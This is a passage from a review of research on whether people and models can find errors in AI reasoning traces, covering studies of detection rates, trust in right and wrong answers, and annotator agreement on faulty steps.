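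Omissions were also the hardest errors to notice. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues showed 800 people one reasoning trace each, some with planted errors. Because each person saw only one trace, earlier examples could not affect their answers. People reported an error in 69.0% of the traces with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the correct traces. These rates give a d′, which measures how well people distinguished faulty traces from correct ones, of about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.7 for omissions.

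If real errors are mostly omissions, an experiment with equal numbers of each error type will overstate how well people find errors. Park and colleagues' participants would catch 58% of errors if the three types were equally common, but only 51% if six in ten errors were omissions and the rest were split equally between the other two types.

The wording of the question may have exaggerated the difficulty, though. Park and colleagues asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error". Someone who noticed a missing premise could truthfully have answered no, especially if the premise seemed too obvious to mention. Language models caught 79% of omissions when the prompt described the possible types of error, up from 31% when it didn't, with no increase in false alarms. A better question might help people too, but Park and colleagues didn't test one.

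Tone also affected how often people reported errors. They did so 50.4% of the time when the reasoning used words like "perhaps" and 40.5% of the time when it used words like "definitely". These averages appear to include the correct traces, so they don't show by themselves whether a confident tone made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad or just less likely to report errors in general.

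The other reason is that a real error may not affect the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions from three leading models and looked for the models' own errors. They found errors in 107 solutions, 24 of which still reached the right answer. A reader who solves the problem independently and compares answers would miss all 24.

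Natural errors are harder to use in an experiment because it's often unclear which step to count as wrong. In a small pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained it. If experts disagree this often, it would be unfair to score an ordinary user against a single "correct" step.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) asked people to judge model-generated answers and name the faulty step, but only as an entrance test for another experiment. To qualify, people had to correctly judge the answers to a school problem and at least four of five harder problems. This screening makes sense if the experiment requires some mathematical skill, but the people who pass will probably be better than most users at finding errors.

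### How common the errors are

The share of faulty traces in an experiment affects how useful its results are. Suppose someone flags 92% of faulty solutions and 7.7% of correct ones, the rates for plain chain of thought in Lim and colleagues' study. With nine faulty solutions for every correct one, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, about 1% of the flagged solutions will be correct. If only 5% of solutions are faulty, about 61% of the flagged solutions will be correct.

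When a system is usually right, a small difference in false alarms can matter more than a large difference in errors caught. Neither experiment had enough correct traces to measure false alarms that precisely.

The right error rate to test depends on the task. The best current models almost never get school mathematics problems wrong, so a session in which nine out of ten solutions are wrong is very unlike using such a model for homework. Errors are more common on hard questions. In the physics study, 35% of the solutions had wrong answers and 45% contained an error somewhere, although newer models would probably do better. A test in which about half of the traces are faulty is close to that rate, but few users could check the physics.

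Error rates can also change how carefully people read. Students who have found mistakes in their first four solutions have good reason to check the fifth, but someone who has seen 50 correct answers in a row may skim the next. None of these experiments tested whether a display that helps alert readers also helps those who have stopped expecting errors.

Simply telling people to look for errors makes an experiment unlike ordinary use. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said they checked an AI's work less when they were in a hurry or when little depended on it. Some deliberately skipped checking work they considered unimportant, and others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. The location scores are therefore best read as measures of how well people can locate errors when asked to.

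### Longer traces

The traces in these experiments were also short. Lim and colleagues used traces that averaged fewer than four steps, and Zhou and colleagues used traces with at most seven. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, designed their display for traces with dozens of steps or more than a hundred.

A rough calculation shows why results from four-step traces are a poor guide to performance on 97-step traces. If people wrongly flag 7.7% of correct four-step traces, and each step is equally likely to cause a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is about 2% per step. Someone who read all 97 steps of a correct trace with the same care would then raise at least one false alarm about 86% of the time. Real readers would probably skim instead, and so raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

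*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used longer traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In one problem, Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model had to find the total. This takes one division and one addition, but 65% of the model's steps went to checking and refining the answer. For a question about the number of years between two events, the share was 88%.

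Eighteen people each saw three traces, one as raw text and one in each of two interactive displays. A language model had grouped the steps into phases and summarized each phase. One display showed the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline, and people could open a phase to read the original text.

People judged the model's final answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases with raw text, 17 of 18 with the blocks and 16 of 18 with the timeline. This shows very little about the displays, because scores were already close to the maximum with raw text, which Felder and colleagues attribute to the easy questions. They planted no errors and didn't ask anyone to find a faulty step.

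The displays did help people describe what the model had done. People's summaries of its strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1.0 with raw text. People also estimated much more accurately how much of the trace was the model checking its work, but the interactive displays showed that percentage, so people only had to read it.

In the task closest to locating a faulty step, people named the step where the model became confident in its answer. Thirteen people got this right with the blocks, 11 with raw text and eight with the timeline. These differences are small, and only the blocks did better than raw text, yet 17 of the 18 people preferred one of the interactive displays to raw text.

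Participants may have been right to prefer summaries for understanding a trace, but summaries may be less helpful for finding errors. They often read the summaries first and opened only the parts that interested them. If a summary describes a faulty calculation as "worked out the total", a reader has little reason to open the full step. Felder and colleagues link every summary to the original text so that people can check it, but their experiment doesn't show how often people would do so when a summarized step contains an error.

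*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, under more realistic conditions, of people checking the work of AI agents. People using an existing display that listed the agent's steps and added summaries missed small errors that had important effects. The researchers then built an interface that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed.

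People found errors faster and felt more confident with the new interface, but their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. The small SQLucid experiment on intermediate results showed a similar pattern.

Agent tasks also lack the fixed answer key that makes school mathematics convenient for these experiments. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's standards for a correct result were partly subjective and could change as they worked. A step that looked fine at first could count as an error once the user had a clearer idea of what they wanted.

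## Controlled experiments on trust in right and wrong answers

Most people who read the steps behind an answer want to decide whether to accept it, which they can do without identifying a faulty step. Steps that help them decide should widen the gap between how often they accept right and wrong answers, while steps that only make answers more convincing should raise both rates about equally. Experiments have found results close to each pattern.

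### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In one of its examples, an AI reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, they can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path themselves.

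An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it's right. Someone who scores 80% alone would accept the AI's right answers and sort the other images themselves, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

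Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let people check whether the AI's answer is right. In some studies, for example, the AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that most influenced the prediction. A person can find the list sensible and still not know whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. The same was true of only three of the other 24 results, and in those three it was true even when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence.

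The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld sorted the cases themselves after the results were known, and some look borderline. For example, they put written rationales for questions about long documents in the "no verification" group in one study and in the "verification" group in another, where the rationales were interactive.

Verification can also work in only one direction. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another path through the maze may still exist. Similarly, checking the names on the list of countries in the Germany and France program can't show whether a country is missing.

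How much of the working is shown also matters. Fok and Weld predict that drawing one path wouldn't help if the question were which of three exits is nearest, because people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, people can easily check a program that finds the most populous of Germany's neighbours if it lists all nine populations, but not if it shows only the final answer.

By this argument, a reasoning trace helps readers who can redo its steps. Most adults can check that 60 inches is 5 feet, but few can check a step in an advanced physics solution. (For a single decision, it matters much less whether the trace is faithful, since a valid proof settles the question however the model found its answer.)

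### The cost of checking

People don't always check an AI's answers, even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. Suppose someone loses a dollar whenever they accept a wrong answer, and expects one answer in twenty to be wrong. A reliable check saves them five cents on average, so it's worth doing only if they would make the effort for less than five cents. People don't calculate this explicitly, but the model predicts that they will check more when checking is easy and when mistakes are expensive.

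Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation, as in much earlier research. In harder mazes, explanations made them accept fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were easier to follow and larger bonuses for accuracy each reduced the number further. In the last study, people put a higher cash value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

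This may be why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one, an AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and explained the total by listing an estimate for each ingredient. Checking those estimates takes about as much effort as estimating the whole meal oneself.

A maze is an unusually favourable test, because anyone can see a line crossing a wall. A short list of familiar countries may be nearly as easy to check. The small SQLucid experiment fits that idea, since intermediate results helped people finish more tasks. Long reasoning traces about unfamiliar subjects are far harder to check.

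### Problems that people can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. They wanted participants who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem.

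Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
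|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the reasoning trace with the answer, rather than the answer alone, raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. If traces persuaded people regardless of correctness, both rates should have risen.

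The gap was also as wide with traces as with arguments for and against, and people judged about 60% of the answers correctly with either display. The paper reports no significant difference between the two in overall accuracy (p = 0.933) or in how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.139).

People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones when they saw either the arguments for and against or the summaries than when they saw the answer alone, although the paper says this was true only of the arguments.

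These gaps are imprecise because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The margin of error on the difference between two gaps is roughly 19 points. The gap for traces is 14.8 points wider than the gap for the answer alone, which is within that margin, so the traces may not have helped. All four kinds of explanation had a wider gap than the answer alone, which is weak evidence that explanations helped, but there is almost no evidence about which kind was best.

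### Do counter-arguments help?

People accepted both right and wrong answers about seven points less often when they saw arguments for and against the answer than when they saw the full trace. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

An example in the paper suggests how this could happen. The model had correctly evaluated an integral, and the argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as mishandling a substitution, but that the model hadn't made. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell that the model avoided them.

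Counter-arguments did best when compared with the one-sided argument. People accepted 46.9% of wrong answers when they saw both sides and 58.0% when they saw only the case in favour. This difference was statistically significant in the paper's more detailed analysis (p = 0.017), though people also accepted fewer right answers when they saw both sides. In the same analysis, people were significantly more accurate with both sides than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), but the simple difference in accuracy was 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0).

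Some evidence supports replacing one-sided explanations with counter-arguments, but none so far shows that counter-arguments improve on showing the trace. More scepticism could still be useful where a wrong answer does serious harm, but it can make people judge fewer answers correctly when a system is usually right. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have judged 72% correctly with the trace and 66% with the arguments for and against. Accepting every answer would have been correct 90% of the time.

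Fok and Weld argue that researchers shouldn't call it over-reliance every time someone accepts a wrong answer. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, it is sensible for the person to accept answers they can't check, even though an answer will occasionally be wrong.

### Summaries and the feeling of understanding

The results for summaries matter most for ordinary users, who often can't see the full trace. The gap was narrower for summaries (15.0 points) than for the trace (21.0), but the difference between the two was well within the margin of error.

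A summary's usefulness may depend on what the reader already knows. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they said they might solve it with more time, they judged 51.8% of answers correctly with a summary, compared with 61.7% with the full trace and 64.0% with arguments for and against. When they said they knew the answer, they judged 79.2% correctly with a summary. These groups are small, but summaries plausibly work better for people who can fill in the missing steps.

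GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries in fewer than 250 words each. Commercial summaries might do better or worse.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they said it had, they accepted far more answers (86.7%, versus 35.6% when they said it hadn't) but judged a smaller share correctly (55.8% versus 66.7%). Feeling that they understood the reasoning was therefore a poor indicator of whether they should accept an answer.

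When asked about how the AI reached its answer, people rated the one-sided argument highest, finding it helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace. This is odd, because another model wrote the argument afterwards, knowing only the question and the answer.

### When reasoning mainly persuades

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case of persuasion. In the experiment, 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mentions the student's effort or a specific achievement, rather than just saying "good job". Everyone judged 20 replies without help, 20 with a verdict from GPT-4, and 20 with the verdict and a written reason for it. In two further conditions, the display highlighted the relevant words in the reply. GPT-4's verdict was right for 16 of every 20 replies.

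Averaged over both groups of participants, the results were:

| | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mistake as the AI, when it was wrong | 53% | 71% | 77% |
| Correct judgements overall | 71% | 72% | 74% |

People made about half of these mistakes without the AI, so its verdicts don't account for all of the 77%.

Written reasons significantly increased the share of wrong verdicts that people followed (p = 0.004), but had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, adding a reason raised acceptance of right verdicts from about 83% to 86% and of wrong ones from 71% to 77%, so the gap between the two shrank from about 12 points to 9. People also took about 11 seconds per reply with reasons, compared with six without. In both cases, their accuracy was below the AI's 80%.

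This is roughly what Fok and Weld would predict. If the AI's reason is that the tutor praised the student's effort, the reader still has to do the original task of deciding whether the praise was specific and sincere enough.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with difficult factual questions. The 308 participants saw responses that the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity and attributed to a fictional model called Theta. Each answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The explanations gave supporting details, but not necessarily as a series of steps.

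Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They could still have been useful if reliance on right answers rose by more. But they also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which could have exposed a mistake.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park and colleagues measured how trust changes when the reasoning itself is faulty. They asked participants to report errors, and also to say how much they agreed with the AI's moral verdict and how far they would trust it to make similar judgements.

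| Reasoning | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Contradictions and invented details, which people usually noticed, reduced both ratings considerably, while omissions, which they usually missed, reduced them much less. So people did respond to bad reasoning when they could see what was wrong with it.

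Confident wording, which had made people report fewer errors, didn't make them agree with the verdict or trust the AI measurably more.

Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the verdict trusted the AI more and reported fewer errors. They interpret this as a sign that agreement makes people less critical. But the same correlation would appear if spotting an error led people to disagree with the verdict. Everyone answered the question about errors first. The trust ratings also combine verdicts that matched the test set's labels with verdicts that didn't, so they measure how much people trusted the AI but not whether that trust was warranted.

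### Sources and visible contradictions

Of the remedies tested so far, providing sources has the strongest support. In a fairly large, preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more.

It's still one experiment, and it used factual questions that a web page can often answer. Sources also help only if they are accurate and people open them. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI search tools often gave inaccurate sources, and another study in which people rarely clicked the links.

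The result fits the argument about verification, because a source gives the reader something to check outside the model's own text. The output of an executed program step does too, so it is reasonable to expect a similar benefit from showing it. However, none of the trust experiments described here used executed programs.

People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. Kim and colleagues suggest that interfaces could highlight contradictions. The evidence for this effect is weaker, since only three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. These contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. An earlier study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition, found the same effect.

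A more elaborate way to show sources had mixed results. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each one with evidence from the papers. It marks claims that have no support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. The list of missing claims is promising because readers often miss omissions.

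Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail to edit an AI-written draft about four papers on Mars exploration, and edited another draft with a simpler interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Their average trust in the AI was lower with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the simpler interface (4.22, p = 0.015). But they kept about as much of the AI's text with both. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the drafts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface (p = 0.313).

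Participants may have doubted the text but lacked the time to act on their doubts. The researchers had asked them to aim for 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half mentioned time pressure. One said they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use. Checking probably still took too much time and effort for the extra information to change what people did.

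One weakness of the reliance measure is that it counts people as relying on the AI even when they check a sentence, find it correct and rightly leave it alone. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't plant errors in the drafts or count existing ones, so the experiment can't show whether the drop in trust was deserved or whether the edited drafts were more accurate. With only 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in how much they edited.

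### Prompts to think first

Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept an AI's work. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such interruptions made people accept less wrong advice but also less right advice, so they did no better overall.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied execution plans, the lists of steps that some AI systems show before or while they do a task. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the resulting drafts. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

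After a first look, one group chose a step and identified the assumption behind it, usually from a short list. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

In separate interviews, one participant said they had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. During the assumptions exercise, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material.

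People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who considered what might fail accepted it most often (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who were given no exercise. So the experiment supports asking people to look for assumptions over asking them to consider what might fail, but it doesn't show that either exercise is better than none.

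The result is harder to interpret because a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the simple averages. In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the no-exercise group's odds of accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002), but in the simple averages it was the most accurate of the four groups. People also did better on the tasks with planted errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the averages.

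The most likely explanation is that the second analysis counted inaccurate feedback as accurate and vice versa. If so, the assumptions exercise may have helped quite a lot. But the paper reports elsewhere that the adjusted difference between these two groups isn't significant, so someone needs to rerun the analysis before designers can rely on it.

Participants rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but those who did both weren't significantly more accurate than people in any other group, including those who had only clicked "Proceed".

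## Human annotation: do people agree on where the error is, and does knowing the place help?

Unless experimenters planted the error, somebody has to read the trace and decide where the model went wrong. Several large projects have paid people to do this, mostly to get data for training and testing models. The results also show how often careful readers agree on the faulty step.

### Near-perfect agreement on simple puzzles

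*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a collection of 2,186 reasoning traces by Google's PaLM 2 model. The traces cover five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places, deducing an order from clues, multi-step arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right sequence.

Software labelled most of the traces for the bracket puzzle. For the other four puzzles, at least three non-experts read each trace, and the majority view became the label. They judged the steps in order and stopped at the first wrong one, so they did not have to decide whether a valid deduction from a false premise counts as an error.

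Annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the error was. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 across the four puzzles. Tyen and colleagues had chosen puzzles in which mistakes would be unambiguous, and they acknowledge that the tasks are artificial.

Annotators can agree and still be wrong. In the arithmetic set, 255 of the 300 traces ended in a wrong answer, but the annotators marked an error in only 238. So in at least 17 traces the answer was wrong but the majority found no wrong step. Perhaps several people missed the same error, or the automatic check rejected some correct answers.

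The clue puzzles had the opposite pattern. Annotators marked an error in 294 of 300 traces, including at least 39 of the 45 that reached the right answer. A word-sorting example shows how a trace with an error can still end correctly. One step leaves "hypochlorite" out of the list, but the last step puts it back in the right place. The annotators' label is correct, but the error would not affect a user who only wanted the sorted list.

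### How much a known location helps

Tyen and colleagues then tested whether PaLM 2 could correct its traces when given the location of the error. They cut each faulty trace just before the marked step, had the model write up to eight new versions of that step, took one that differed from the original, and let the model finish. They did not tell the model what was wrong. For comparison, they did the same from a randomly chosen place.

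| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed: marked step | Wrong answers fixed: random step | Right answers spoiled: marked step | Right answers spoiled: random step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Order from clues | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

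Restarting from a random step also fixed some answers, so knowing the error's location accounted for 7 to 24 percentage points of the gain. That is substantial, but most wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model restarted from exactly the right step, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result in saying that models "can correct" errors.

The right answers that the method spoils matter more as a model improves. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the method would raise a model's accuracy on the object puzzles from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%. By the same formula, it lowers accuracy once the model is right more than about 87% of the time. This assumes that right answers contain faulty steps as often as they did in the sample, which had only 45 right answers for most puzzles. A better model would probably write traces with fewer faulty steps and so lose less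 accuracy.

Tyen and colleagues simulated locating errors with varying accuracy and concluded that the location needs to be right only about 60% to 70% of the time to be useful. The students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment were roughly that accurate on short school problems, so a button that makes the model try again from the step a user clicks on could plausibly help.

But this experiment had no users. It also says little about whether people can repair a step themselves once they know where it is.

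### Experts disagree about harder problems

PRM800K, the best-known collection of marked steps, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* for process supervision, which means training a model on whether each step is right instead of only on whether the final answer is right.

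Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step as positive, neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative, and stop at the first negative one. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route. Most of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, but the then-current version of the model that scored steps had rated them highly.

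To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers also mixed test questions into the labellers' ordinary work and removed people whose quality fell too far. The pass mark sets a minimum for agreement with the researchers, but it doesn't measure how often two labellers chose the same step.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives figures on annotator agreement. The researchers recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest error, if any, in solutions by open models. Even these experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people marked each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three had given the same answer. The researchers dropped solutions that never reached three matching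 answers.

| Source of problems | First three agreed, faulty solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Annotators naturally agree less on faulty solutions, since they can mark any of several steps as the error but have only one way to mark a solution as fully correct.

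The table also overstates how often the annotators agreed, because it omits the roughly 30% of solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, nearly all for lack of agreement. With those included, the first three experts agreed on only about 46% of the solutions they marked. Discarding disputed cases makes the labels reliable, but scores on ProcessBench probably overstate how well anyone would do on new solutions as a result.

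The physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues is consistent with this. Its annotators agreed on the faulty step in 43% of comparisons, although in another 21% their choices were one step apart. The biggest source of disagreement in their discussions was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then drops it. The researchers decided to count false claims made during such attempts as errors, but not the choice of a bad approach itself.

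### Two reasonable answers

Some disagreements come from carelessness or lack of knowledge, but others remain when both annotators understand the solution perfectly. Suppose an $80 coat is reduced by 25%, and the shop then takes another 10% off the reduced price. A model works out the final price like this:

1. The coat costs $80 and has two discounts, 25% and then 10%.
2. The two discounts can be combined into one.
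3. 25 + 10 = 35.
4. The total reduction is 35% of $80, which is $28.
5. The coat costs $80 − $28 = $52.

The right answer is $54, because the first discount brings the price down to $60 and the second takes off another $6.

One annotator marks step 2, reading it as the wrong assumption that the discounts can be added together. Another marks step 4 because $28 is the first false figure. Step 2 is true if it means combining the discounts properly, into 32.5%, and the sum in step 3 is correct.

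Who is right depends on the instructions. Yeadon and colleagues ask for the first false claim, which favours step 4. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tells models to look for the step where a key decision derailed the reasoning, which favours step 2.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, explain why reading forwards tends to find the later step. They check whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and whether it properly supports the next step. Someone who reads from the top makes only the first check. Step 2 passes that check because combining discounts is sensible, but it fails the second because nothing in it justifies adding 25 and 10.

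Wang and colleagues prove that no method can always find where an error first appears using only the first question. Their method uses both questions, splits the suspicious part of the trace into smaller steps, and then compares the possible origins of the error.

Annotators also need a rule for step 5, where the subtraction is correct but the result is wrong. Zheng and colleagues consider such steps too debatable to label, so they record only the earliest error. Other projects do label them:

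- *AutoPRM* (2024) counts every step after the first significant error as incorrect.
- *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a later step as wrong if it uses the earlier error to get further, but not if it merely restates it.
- *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) has a separate "cascading error" label for steps that inherit a mistake. Its three annotators agreed with one another 89% to 93% of the time on logic puzzles.

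Under these rules, the coat solution could have one faulty step or several, so error counts from different projects aren't comparable.

### Steps that a machine can rerun

Annotators can test their opinions about an error by changing an executed program and running it again, which they can't do with a plain reasoning trace. If someone thinks the Or in the Germany and France program is the error, they can change it to And, rerun the program and see whether it returns 3.

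Rerunning a program doesn't always settle where it first went wrong, though. A program for the coat would add 25 and 10 and get 35 every time. The annotators could get $54 by combining the discounts correctly or by applying the second one to the reduced price. Since both repairs work, the two annotators could still disagree about which step was the error.

None of these projects asked people to mark faulty steps in knowledge-base programs. People would probably agree more on where the errors are in these programs than they do in written traces.

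*LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a written proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. If the translation fails the check, the step counts as incorrect. This avoids disagreements between annotators but introduces translation errors. In one example, a sound step that used a fact about divisibility was labeled "incorrect" because the Lean version referred to a theorem in a form that the software didn't accept.

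### Long traces take a lot of time

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench from 1,236 long traces on mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens, or more than 3,000 words. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, 16 per trace on average, and wrote a short summary of each. Annotators then judged every section and, for each faulty one, identified the first wrong step, explained the error and corrected it.

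Each trace had three annotators and two reviewers, and five more people spot-checked traces across the collection. Most annotators had a master's degree or doctorate in the relevant subject. Each trace cost about $15. He et al. calculated the annotators' consistency rate and ordered revisions when it was too low, but they don't publish the rate.

In a long trace, the first error may not matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) used language models to map which steps depend on which, and found that the final answer did not depend on about 89% of the errors in DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. A manual check of unused errors found that the model had switched to another strategy in 40% of cases and corrected itself in 33%. Marking the first error would therefore often send the reader to a step that the model later abandoned.

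Projects on AI agents therefore tend to ask for the decisive error instead. *TrajAudit* (2026) tells annotators to mark a step only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still exploring several possibilities. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each looked for the critical step. Their agreement, on a scale much like Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91 for one set of tasks but 0.67 for longer, code-heavy ones.

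*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most time-consuming of these collections. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 agent logs. Some of the agents had searched the web to answer questions, and others had tried to fix software bugs. Marking a log took 30 to 40 minutes, and four rounds of checking added 20 minutes each, for a total of nearly two hours per log, or about 275 hours for the whole collection.

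Even so, the annotators can't have read everything. The average bug-fixing log is about 617,000 tokens long. At three quarters of a word per token, they would have had to read more than 11,000 words a minute to finish one in 40 minutes. Skimming makes sense because much of a raw log is formatting and repeated text, but the annotators may well have missed some errors.

Deshpande and colleagues infer high agreement from the fact that reviewers changed only 5.3% to 5.6% of the entries they checked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because reviewers may have been inclined to accept the first annotator's labels if they could see them, and because most entries contain no error, which makes agreement easy. If the checked logs were typical and reviewers changed only faulty entries, they would have changed nearly a fifth of the faulty entries.

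Annotators in all these projects had advantages that ordinary users lack, such as training, pay and written rules, and in some cases the right answer. Many also knew that the trace probably contained an error. Their results are best treated as a rough upper limit on what an unaided user could do with the same trace.

### Automatic error location in 2026

Models were poor at this task in 2023. The best of the five that Tyen and colleagues tested, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no error, for 52.9% of traces when it judged them one step at a time. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test with newer models:

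| Puzzle | GPT-4, whole trace at once | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 64.3% |
| Tracking objects | 62.3% | 92.0% |
| Order from clues | 40.7% | 82.7% |
| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 91.0% |
| Brackets | 17.1% | 88.7% |

OpenAI released o3 in 2025, so current models may do better still, but there may be little room for improvement on some of the puzzles. Four quite different models scored between 90% and 92% on arithmetic, as one would expect if some of the remaining labels were wrong. The 17 or more wrong answers without a marked error could account for part of the gap to 100%.

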